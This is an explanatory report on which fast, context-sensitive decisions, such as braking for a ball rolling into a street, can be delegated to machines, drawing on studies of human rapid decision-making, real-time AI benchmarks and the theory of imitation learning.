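# Fast, Context-Sensitive Decisions by Machines, and Which of Them Can Safely Be Delegated

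## What a fast, context-sensitive decision is, and what delegating one means

A fast, context-sensitive decision is one that loses its value if made late, and in which the right choice depends on more than the signal that prompted it. Drivers, nurses and goalkeepers make such decisions all the time, often in situations that don't exactly match any they have faced before. Machines now make some of them too, from automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars to the software that drives driverless taxis. Engineers, companies and regulators therefore have to settle which of these decisions a machine may make and what role a person keeps.

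A car travelling at 50 km/h on a residential street covers 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 13.9 metres in a second. Suppose something small and pale rolls out between two parked cars 25 metres ahead. If it is a plastic bag, the driver should carry on, because braking hard risks a collision from behind. If it is a dog, the driver should brake but not swerve into oncoming traffic. If it is a child's ball, the driver should brake hard, because a child who is not yet in view may be following it. A sensor that reports only size, position and speed could give the same reading in all three cases.

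### Four properties of a decision

The difficulty of making a fast, context-sensitive decision and the risk of delegating it depend on how much time is available, what context the decision requires, how much harm an error would do, and whether anyone can undo the decision.

The time budget is how long the decider can wait before the decision loses its value. Suppose hard braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, which is reasonable on dry tarmac. The car then needs about 12 metres to stop. That leaves 13 metres, or 0.93 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take effect. After that, the value falls gradually. A car that starts braking after 1.2 seconds still reaches the ball, but at about 28 km/h, and a child is far more likely to survive being hit at that speed than at 50 km/h.

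*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), a collection of real-time environments for AI agents that work from images, turns the same idea into a formal test. A task counts as real-time only if the world changes even when the agent does nothing, and an action loses value, or loses its advantage over doing nothing, during a delay that still leaves success possible. A task fails the test if the agent can choose well without looking, using only a clock and a memory of past moves. The pace of the task determines the length of the delay, regardless of how fast current models are.

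Context means the facts beyond the immediate signal that change which action is right. *Duck Versus Catch*, a Simons Foundation article on the neuroscience of context, gives the example of a flying object, which people try to catch at a baseball game but duck on a rock face. They switch between these responses faster than the brain could restructure its circuits. To study how, Mehrdad Jazayeri's group at MIT trained monkeys to reproduce the interval between two flashes, or to produce one 50 percent longer, depending on a coloured cue. Recordings from 100 to 200 neurons showed that the cue shifted the activity of the same cells into a separate but similarly shaped region of possible activity patterns, with no rewiring.

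*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column from around 2022 in Communications of the ACM, argues that a trained neural network cannot take account of context, because training fixes its internal rules and retraining is too slow to do in real time. But Jazayeri's group also trained artificial networks on the monkeys' task, and a single network handled both cues, so fixed connections do not rule out fast switching. A narrower version of the column's argument is still serious. Both cues had occurred in training, whereas a machine on the street will meet things that had not. Researchers call such a difference between the situations in training and those in use *distribution shift*. A street is an *open environment*, one whose possible situations nobody can list in advance. Besides the bag, the dog and the ball, the machine may meet a rolling dustbin or a man on his knees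 looking for his glasses.

Some errors on the street do far more harm than others. A needless stop causes a jolt and perhaps a dented bumper, but failing to stop for a child may kill the child, so a driver should brake even if a child is unlikely to follow the ball. Whether an action can be reversed matters as much. The driver can release the brake after a second look but can't undo a swerve into a lorry. Reversible steps also give the driver more time. If the driver had slowed to 30 km/h on entering the street, the time budget at 25 metres would have been about 2.5 seconds.

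The same column recounts a case in which all four properties were at their worst. In August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an algorithm that looked for suspicious patterns of movement tagged a car approaching the airport as a likely suicide bomber. The human operator, who reportedly had a doubt but no time to resolve it, authorised the strike, which killed a family.

### From observation to effect

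*Latency* and *action age* are two measures of delay that are easy to confuse. Latency is the time between an observation and the system's answer to it. Action age is the time between the observation and the moment the chosen action takes effect. If the car's computer needs 0.3 seconds to decide to brake and the brakes need another 0.2 to build pressure, the latency is 0.3 seconds and the action age is 0.5 seconds, during which the car travels 6.9 metres. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for language models that play video games, and gives an example from Snake. The model chose to turn left, which was safe at the moment of observation. But its answer took 824 milliseconds and the game moved every 667, so the snake had already gone one step down when the turn took effect, and it ran into a deadly obstacle.

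The model's response time is only part of the delay before a machine acts. *RT-Safe* (2026) tests safety in a simulated world with traffic rules. That world keeps moving while the software assembles the model's input, calls the model, receives the response and parses it. No action starts until the whole response has arrived.

Many tests remove all of this by using a *paused clock*, which stops the environment while the system decides. On a *live clock*, the environment keeps moving. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) offers both, plus a third clock that advances the environment according to how much text the model generates, so a faster server doesn't change the result.

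Having to act in real time also changes what a decision-maker is. A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, by which a system turns observations into actions. In the textbook setting, it is a mathematical function that takes no time to run. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), a paper on learning by trial and reward, points out that in real time the agent becomes a procedure that runs while the world advances, frame by frame. If no action is ready, the environment applies a default, typically doing nothing. With that default, a car moving at 13.9 metres per second travels another 13.9 metres for every second its system spends deciding.

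Braking for the ball also brings the car behind closer and changes the view past the parked cars. A *closed loop* is a test in which each action changes what the system faces next, as braking does here. In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish closed loops from single-step tests, which give the system a recorded situation, ask for one action and compare that action with a reference. A system can score well on single-step tests even if its own actions would lead it into situations it handles badly.

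Makers of automated vehicles try to contain the problem by specifying an *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions, such as place, speed and weather, in which they intend the system to work. A domain might cover the mapped streets of one city, at speeds below 60 km/h and without snow. This narrows the open environment considerably, but unexpected objects can still enter the road, for example from between two parked cars.

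### Kinds of machine decider

Fixed reflexes are rules that engineers write in advance, such as "brake fully if the time to collision falls below a threshold". They are quick and predictable, and they use only the context written into the rule.

Learned control policies map sensor readings to steering, braking or motor commands many times a second. Some are trained by *behaviour cloning*, which means learning to predict what a demonstrator did in recorded situations. Others are trained by trial and error in simulation.

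Reasoning models are language models that write intermediate steps before they answer. They can take in a lot of context, but they are slow. The one that Pan and colleagues tested took about 19 seconds per response, during which the car would travel about 260 metres.

Decision models return probabilities over a fixed list of options in one pass, without writing text. TypeSafe AI released one, Jev, in early access on 15 September 2026 (AI Engineer, *Jev CEO*, 2026). OpenAI announced its Decisions API two weeks later. According to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI claims that latency on some tasks fell from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 14 to 42 metres during the longer delay and about 2 metres during the shorter one.

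The probabilities are useful only if they are *calibrated*, so that, for example, about 70 percent of the cases a model gives a 70 percent probability turn out as predicted. A model must also separate likely cases from unlikely ones. As Roitman (2026) notes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a spam filter that gives every message the average rate of spam is perfectly calibrated and useless. Roitman argues that a text-writing model is a wasteful source of probabilities, because it would have to be asked the same question 97 times to estimate a probability to within ten percentage points, and 9,604 times to get within one. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only when the probability has to be estimated by resampling. Chen and colleagues obtained probabilities from open language models in a single pass, by reading off how likely the model was to begin its answer with each option's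 label.

### System 1 and System 2

Sellers and researchers often call decision models "System 1" or "System One" models. The term comes from psychology, where Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced it and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is quick, automatic and effortless thought, such as recognising a face, while System 2 is slow and deliberate, as in long division. Kumari (2026) reports in *What is Jev?* that TypeSafe uses the label for models that make the fast decisions inside software, with long explanations left to other models.

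Roitman says that applying this division to software is an analogy. Psychologists dispute the division even in people. Some see one system whose properties vary by degrees, and others point out that speed, effort and awareness don't always go together in experiments, so a thought can be both fast and deliberate. The analogy is looser still in software, because the two "systems" may be the same network. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI serves its Decisions API through GPT-6 Luna, a language model that also writes text, and that Microsoft made its decision model by further training an ordinary open language model. *SO-Arena* (2026), a comparison of 21 models, includes one that switches between the two modes by itself. The label therefore describes how a model delivers its answer, and doesn't show that the model has a driver's intuition about balls and children.

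Companies also combine fast and slow models in one product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a quick model, a reasoning model and a router that picks between them for each request, which is itself a fast, context-sensitive decision.

### Degrees of delegation

FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently doing what a person used to do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), treated automation as a matter of degree. They split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and argued that designers can automate each stage to a different extent. Their ten-level scale for choosing an action runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides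 everything and ignores the human. Four degrees of delegation cover most of the scale.

| Degree of delegation | Levels | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | 2–4 | A warning sounds; the driver brakes or does not |
| The machine acts after approval | 5 | The car proposes to brake and waits for a button |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | 6 | The car announces that it will brake and allows a moment to cancel |
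| The machine acts alone | 7–10 | The car brakes, and informs the driver afterwards or not at all |

The middle rows look absurd for a car because there is so little time. People need a good part of the 0.93 seconds available just to react, so a request for approval uses up the time in which braking would have helped. The same arrangement is sensible for a customer's refund, where an hour's wait does little harm and the company can correct most mistakes. The degree of delegation on paper can also differ from the degree in practice. In the Afghan case, the operator had formal power of approval (level 5), but the window was so short that the algorithm's output settled the matter. The scale is therefore useful for describing how a decision is delegated, but it is a poor guide to what will happen in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, two researchers on human operators, similarly warn that models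 of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

Designers can delegate some stages of a decision and keep others. In a customer-support example from TypeSafe, reported by AI Engineer, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks eligibility and applies the limit. The company delegates the judgement about language but decides about money using rules it wrote itself. A system can also pass a decision to a person or a slower system instead of acting, which is called *deferral*. The *fallback* is whatever takes over, which may be a person, another system or a default action such as pulling over. Deferral works only as well as the fallback, which also needs time to act. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and they would judge a design first by its effects on people's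 workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill.

Delegating braking to a machine means delegating every future braking decision, including those in situations nobody has imagined. Evidence about these decisions has to come from several kinds of study, because each leaves out something that matters on the street. Single-step tests leave out time pressure and the consequences of each decision, and *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark with images, video and sound, found that accuracy on fixed questions did not predict progress in a closed loop. Live-clock experiments add time pressure, but mostly in games, where a collision only loses points. Crash records cover real harm on real streets, but only in the places and weather in which a company chose to drive, and the worst errors are so rare that it may take years to estimate a meaningful rate. Studies of people measure how well a driver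 takes over from a machine, but not how often the driver will have to. Learning theory can prove that copying human drivers leaves certain gaps, but only under assumptions that may not hold on a given street.

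## Studies of how people decide within seconds

To build a machine that brakes for a child's ball as well as a good driver does, designers need to know how drivers decide to brake and how often they fail. Psychologists have studied fast decisions by interviewing experts after emergencies, timing simple choices in laboratories and analysing recordings of near-crashes.

### Fireground commanders

In 1985 the US Army hired a small research company to find out how experienced people decide when time is short and lives are at stake. The company studied fire officers who command crews at the scene. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers about 32 difficult or unusual incidents. The officers had 23 years of experience on average. Each officer first told the whole story, and the interviewers then went back over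 it along a timeline, asking what the officer had seen and known at each step. They marked a decision point wherever the officer could have done something else, 156 in all.

The officers made 122 of the 156 decisions (78 percent) in less than a minute. In 127 cases (81 percent) they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what that type called for, without considering other options. In 11 cases they had to invent a course of action. They compared options in only 18 cases. Eight of those came from a single week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was unlike any fire the local crews had fought. The officers mostly didn't feel that they had been making decisions.

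Klein and colleagues called this pattern the *recognition-primed decision*. A commander matches what he sees to a prototype, a general type of situation built up from many earlier ones. The prototype includes goals, expectations about what should happen next, and a list of actions with the most typical one first. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first action. If it works in his imagination, he gives the order. If it almost works, he adjusts it, and if it doesn't work, he moves on to the next. Because he doesn't have to compare the options with each other, he always has an action he could take.

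One of the incidents shows all the steps. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front, but she was face down and he judged that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles easily from behind, and ordered it less than a minute after arriving. The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a plain rope. His method had quickly produced an option that looked workable but was not the best available.

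Expectations matter as much as the queue of actions. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit the normal pattern of a fire.

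Interviews after the event can't establish how the officers decided, because an officer may have rejected an option too quickly to notice or remember it. Klein and colleagues tried to guard against finding what they hoped for by pressing first for signs of deliberation and accepting other descriptions only when they found none. But they often had to suggest the alternatives themselves, including ones that only a novice would consider, so the 81 percent depends partly on how broadly they defined a decision point. They didn't formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision alike, and their counts of deliberated decisions differ slightly (18 in the tables, 16 in the discussion). They did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct, and they interviewed no novices, so the study can't show that recognition led to better choices than comparison would have.

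### The drift-diffusion model

The interviews also say little about decisions that take a fraction of a second, since the officers could rarely time anything more finely than "immediately". For those, psychologists use laboratory tasks in which a person sees something ambiguous and presses one of two buttons, many times over. The best-known model of such choices is the *drift-diffusion model*, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a boundary. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, give its usual equation:

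dD = v dt + σ dW

Here D is the evidence accumulated so far, the drift v is the average rate at which it builds up, and σ dW is random noise of strength σ. The person chooses one response when D reaches a, and the other when it reaches −a. On the street, a might stand for "brake" and −a for "carry on". The measured response time also includes the time needed to take in the scene and move a hand or foot, which the model adds separately.

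If the drift is constant and points towards the right answer, and D starts at zero, midway between the boundaries, the probability P of a correct choice and the mean decision time T are:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/σ²))

T = a(2P − 1) / v

The second formula follows from the first. When the decision ends, D equals a with probability P and −a with probability 1 − P, so its average is a(2P − 1). Evidence builds up at an average rate of v, so dividing that average by v gives the average decision time.

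With a drift of 1, noise of 1, and boundaries at 1 and −1, P is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 percent, and T is 0.76 seconds. Moving the boundaries to 0.5 and −0.5 cuts the time to 0.23 seconds but lowers accuracy to 73 percent. The table adds a more cautious decider and one with better evidence.

| Boundaries | Drift | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| ±1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
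| ±2 | 1 | 98% | 1.93 s |
| ±1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |

The decision in the third row takes longer than the 0.93 seconds a driver has to spare. The decision in the fourth row is just as accurate but takes a quarter of the time, because the evidence is twice as strong. Experience may help a fire officer in the same way. An officer who knows which cue to look at gets more evidence per second, and so can be both faster and more accurate.

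In the model, expectations shift the starting point. Suppose a driver on a street full of children starts at 0.5, halfway to "brake". If braking is right, the driver brakes 97 percent of the time, in 0.44 seconds on average. If carrying on is right, the driver brakes needlessly 36 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent from a neutral start. The extra needless stops are worth accepting because a needless stop does much less harm than hitting a child.

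In real traffic, evidence grows stronger as a car approaches. Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications that applied evidence-accumulation models to braking, crossing, overtaking and similar decisions. In nearly all of these models, the drift, or average rate of accumulation, changes over time. In several comparisons, they explained the timing of responses better than a fixed delay did. But they did not consistently outperform other kinds of model, and researchers had tested most of them only on the data used to fit them. The models describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy well, but that doesn't establish that a driver's brain accumulates evidence this way.

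### Drivers' response times

For years, people who analysed crashes used fixed reaction times. An influential 2000 review by Green gave 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for events a driver expects, 1.25 seconds for common but unexpected signals such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for surprise intrusions. In *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, published by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, Engström, Liu and colleagues argue that such figures don't carry over to real traffic, because response time depends on how the situation unfolds and it is often unclear when to start timing. A driver expects the car ahead to brake at a red light and may already be slowing, but would be surprised by the same brake lights on an open motorway.

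Engström and colleagues therefore measure response time from the first observation that contradicts what the driver expected. One way to measure surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the driver gave the observation. In base 2, an observation the driver thought 50 percent likely carries 1 bit of surprise, and one the driver thought 1 percent likely carries 6.6 bits. In their account, surprise accumulates until the driver gives up the old belief ("the car ahead will carry on") and acts, much as evidence accumulates in the drift-diffusion model. The driver responds sooner when surprising evidence arrives faster.

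They tested this on recordings from a US project in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors. In 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, annotators marked the first surprising evidence and the moment at which the car ahead was clearly looming larger. The time between the two is the *ramp-up time*. The best-fitting line was:

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

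The correlation was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for roughly 30 percent of the variation between events. Average response times across four simulator studies fit the same pattern, ranging from 1.04 seconds, where the gap was shortest and the car ahead braked hardest, to 3.16 seconds in a much gentler scenario.

These response times run until the car starts to slow, so they can be compared with the 0.93 seconds available on the residential street. If the ball's appearance makes the danger obvious at once, the average driver starts slowing after 0.63 seconds, with 0.3 seconds to spare. If the danger takes more than about 0.64 seconds to become clear, the average driver brakes too late to stop short of the ball. This is a rough guide at best, because the line comes from cars following other cars. The line also describes only attentive drivers, because the researchers excluded 14 of the 60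 events they examined when the driver was looking away, and another five when the driver did not respond.

Drivers take much longer to respond when they can't tell what another car is going to do. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, put people in a driving simulator in which an oncoming car suddenly steered towards their lane. The participants responded 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the intrusion began, according to Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. When the other car cut across steeply, most escaped towards the opposite lane. When it came over only slightly, they typically passed it on the shoulder side. In the intermediate version, most crashed. The time to collision was the same in all three versions, so they probably crashed because the other car's path was hardest to predict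 in the intermediate one and left no clear way out. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes the same kind of behaviour as a sequence of stimulus, wait and response.

Schumann and colleagues also built a simulated driver that accumulates surprise, assumes that others will probably obey the rules of the road, and considers a limited number of plans. It crashed in 82 percent of the ambiguous runs. When they let it consider ten times as many plans, it still crashed in 52 percent, which suggests that more computation would prevent only some of these crashes. They had tuned the model by hand to reproduce the human results, so the match is weak evidence about how people think.

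Surprise also wears off quickly, so a test that repeats the same emergency soon stops measuring how drivers respond to the unexpected. In a Canadian simulator study, a car turned into the participant's path without giving way. Participants' response times and crash rates changed significantly when this happened again, so Schumann and colleagues used only the first encounters.

### When quick judgement deserves trust

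Klein, who had spent much of his career admiring experts, and Daniel Kahneman, who had long shown that intuitive judgements go wrong, set out to map their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They argue that skilled intuition is recognition, and that it develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus in the field that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

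Firefighting and nursing meet these conditions fairly well, since a building about to collapse or an infant with an infection usually shows early signs. Long-term political forecasting doesn't, and experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early 20th-century physician was often right about which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself, because he checked his hunches by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients.

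A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but they can learn which bets are good. People can also be skilled at one part of a job and not at another, which is probably true of driving. Drivers get constant practice at ordinary braking and see the result at once, but many will never have to stop for a child running into the road. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, we have good reason to trust a driver's judgment of stopping distances, but much less reason to trust the same driver's first emergency swerve.

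People can't tell by feel which of their intuitions are skilled. A wrong answer can easily feel right, as a well-known puzzle shows. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90 percent at less selective ones, although a few seconds of checking would have revealed the mistake. A driver's or a nurse's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a quick judgement is correct.

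People also often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared people's judgements with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the people did better in eight, and there was no difference in the other 65. The studies largely involved noisy prediction problems, where Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do better because a formula can pick up weak cues and apply them consistently. They also expect machines to do better where cues are so reliable that people's errors come mostly from lapses of attention, as with automatic trains at airports. A street falls between these extremes, so these results are a poor guide to decisions made there.

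Feedback is harder to learn from when each decision changes the next one. *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents* (Gonzalez, 2023) reviews research on such *dynamic decision-making*, in which people control a changing system step by step, as a machine does in a closed loop. People often do this badly, and in some tasks their decisions stayed poor even with full and immediate feedback, unlimited time and strong incentives. Delayed feedback, time pressure and a heavy workload make learning harder. People who learn from experience also tend to act as if rare events were even rarer than they are. A driver who has passed thousands of parked cars without incident may well underestimate the chance that a child will come out from between them.

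Gonzalez's own theory, *instance-based learning*, is similar to Klein's. In this theory, people store instances, each consisting of a situation, an action and how well it turned out. In a new situation they recall similar instances and choose the action with the best expected result, giving more weight to instances they are more likely to recall. The two theories differ on what people remember. Klein and colleagues looked for decisions guided by individual past events, found only three cases, and concluded that the officers' memories of many fires had merged into general types. But people may draw on instances without being aware of it, so interviews can't decide between the theories.

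*How Humans and Machines Navigate Complex Situations*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people can also generalise to options they have never tried. In an online game, 241 people searched a grid for valuable tiles, with far fewer clicks than there were tiles. They worked out from a few clicks how values clustered and used this to decide where to look next. The game limited clicks rather than time, though, so the result doesn't show that people can generalise this well in under a second.

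### What a copy can and can't pick up

One argument for copying a person's judgements with a formula is that the formula can be more accurate than the person. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because they kept each clinician's way of weighing the scores but removed the inconsistency. However, the formulas used the same 11 scores that the clinicians saw.

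Kahneman and Klein recount a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. By going through specific incidents with them, the researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A hospital's records might show when a nurse called a doctor but omit the cues that prompted the call if nobody had thought to write them down.

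Driving logs have the same gap. They show when and how hard a driver braked, and perhaps what the car's sensors picked up, but not which part of the scene the driver was responding to. One driver may slow down because of a ball and another because a child on the pavement has just turned her head, yet their logs can be nearly identical. A policy trained to predict the braking could then learn to rely on something else that happened to be present both times. Learning theorists have formally worked out when missing cues cause imitation to fail. Emergencies are also so rare in driving data that, as Schumann and colleagues note, models trained on the data alone do poorly at reproducing how people avoid collisions.

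Gonzalez warns that a program can match the outcomes of people's decisions without following the same process, and may then fail to predict how people adapt when the task changes. Some of the missing cues can be recovered by asking experts in the right way. One of the researchers who had studied the nurses later worked with a colleague to confirm the cues at a second hospital and turn them into a training programme for new staff. Fire officers' cues may be harder to pass on. One of the officers Klein studied ordered his men off a factory roof because it felt spongy, and Klein and colleagues concluded that nobody can describe that feeling to someone who hasn't walked on both solid and spongy roofs.

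## Theory of what copying human decisions can teach

A policy copied from recordings of good drivers can fail in two ways. It may get into situations that the drivers avoided, so the recordings contain nothing for it to copy. Or the drivers may have been responding to something the recordings leave out, as the neonatal nurses were. The theory of *imitation learning*, or learning from demonstrations, covers both problems. The two problems need different remedies, and collecting more recordings of the same kind often solves neither.

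### Behaviour cloning as an algorithm

Behaviour cloning turns copying a person into an ordinary prediction problem. Engineers record n runs of a demonstrator doing the task, each lasting T steps. At every step they store the state s, meaning what the sensors picked up, and the action a that the demonstrator took. They then choose a family of policies, usually all the possible settings of one neural network, and search for the member that best predicts the recorded actions. The simplest measure of fit is the share of steps on which a policy π picks a different action:

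L(π) = (number of steps where π(s) ≠ a) / nT

In practice, engineers often train with the *logarithmic loss* instead, which sums −log π(a | s) over all the steps, where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives the recorded action. If the driver braked, the step adds 0.11 to the loss when the policy gave braking a probability of 90 percent, and 4.6 when it gave 1 percent. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, developers train language models to predict text with the same loss, so those models also begin by copying what people have done.

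Copying human decisions is appealing in large part because nobody has to define a good action. Showing a robot how to grasp a cup is often much easier than writing a formula that scores grasps.

Prediction methods normally assume that the cases met in use come from the same source as the training cases. This holds for a program that sorts photographs, since mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next. But when a program steers a car slightly too far to the left, it has to base its next decision on a slightly different view of the street.

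### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose the cloned policy disagrees with the demonstrator on an average fraction ε of steps, measured in the states that the demonstrator visits. Suppose also that each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is then at most Tε. After the first disagreement, the policy may be in a state that no recording covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. At most T steps remain, so the extra cost compared with the demonstrator is at most:

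Tε × T = T²ε

Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the extra cost. Ross and Bagnell also constructed a small problem in which the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length, so no proof can guarantee slower growth for every task.

For example, suppose a policy has a 0.1 percent chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, and drives for 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. If it recovers from each error at once, it gets 1 step wrong on average. If it never recovers, step t is right only if every step up to and including it was right, so step t is wrong with probability 1 − 0.999^t. Summing this from t = 1 to t = 1,000 gives about 368 wrong steps on average.

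| Steps | Wrong steps if the policy recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 |

Learning to recover from errors helps far more than better accuracy does. Halving the error rate cuts the number of wrong steps only from 368 to 213, and getting down to one wrong step would take an error rate about 500 times lower than the original. At the original error rate, a policy that needs ten steps to get back to normal after each error would get only about 10 of the 1,000 steps wrong.

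*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows the problem in practice. The researchers trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. The program chose a steering angle five times a second from an image of the screen shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. With behaviour cloning, the kart fell off just as often no matter how many laps by a human expert the researchers added to the training data. The expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained very few recoveries from mistakes.

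A similar problem occurred in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the demonstrator was a planning program that played almost perfectly. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so no recording covered being pressed against one. The cloned player often got stuck in that position. Skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them.

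### Asking the demonstrator about the policy's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, called *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), gets the missing examples by letting the policy make its own mistakes:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states.
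4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the engineers keep whichever policy does best in a separate test. In the early rounds, the demonstrator can make some decisions so that a poor first policy doesn't spend time in states a better one would never reach.

On the floating track, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. The DAgger-trained Mario learned to get unstuck because the later rounds included obstacles at close range.

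DAgger also has a better guarantee. With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus an amount that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in the states that the policies themselves reach, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a car drifts 20 centimetres to the left, a good driver can correct it within a second or so, so u is small. If the car swerves into the path of a lorry, even an excellent driver may be unable to prevent a crash. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than plain cloning's. DAgger therefore helps most with errors that someone can still correct, and much less with the irreversible ones that worry people most about delegating decisions.

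It can also take a lot of time and risk causing harm. A person had to label about 15,000 images from the kart's 15 laps, but the track was virtual, so falling off it did no harm. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that real attempts use up time, equipment and human supervision, and that a failure can damage objects or leave the robot unable to continue. A car has to fail to brake for a ball before it can learn what a driver would do next. A safety driver can take over before any harm is done, but then the car never reaches the later states for which it has no examples. A simulator avoids the danger, but it contains only the objects that someone thought to include.

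A demonstrator's answers may also be worse than their actions. Someone labeling a video at a desk doesn't feel the car move and can take as long as they like to decide. The fire officer who judged a factory roof by its sponginess could not have done so from a recording.

### When cloning can do without this help

Many theorists took these results to mean that learning from recordings alone is inherently worse than questioning the demonstrator during training. Foster, Block and Misra challenged this in 2024 by analysing whole runs instead of single steps.

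Their central argument is fairly simple. Imagine the demonstrator and the policy starting from the same place and meeting the same chance events. Their two runs are identical until they first disagree. The probability p that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and recordings of the demonstrator are enough to estimate it. If R is the most that can be at stake in a whole run, the policy loses at most pR on average. The older analysis limited p only indirectly, by multiplying the error rate per step by the number of steps. The logarithmic loss adds up over a whole run and so controls p directly. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, and whose rule belongs to the chosen family, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

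loss compared with the demonstrator ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

|Π| is the number of policies in the family and n the number of recorded runs. The length of each run, T, does not appear. With a million candidate policies and δ at 5 percent, about 14,000 recorded runs guarantee a loss of at most 1 percent of R, whether each run lasts a hundred steps or a hundred thousand. If every step can gain or lose one point, R equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T, not T².

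This is consistent with the 368 wrong steps. With a 0.1 percent error rate per step, 63 percent of 1,000-step runs contain at least one error. Foster and colleagues show that more recordings can lower that percentage, and that longer runs don't necessarily require more recordings. If only 1 percent of runs contained an error, the policy would get at most 10 of 1,000 steps wrong on average, even if it never recovered from an error.

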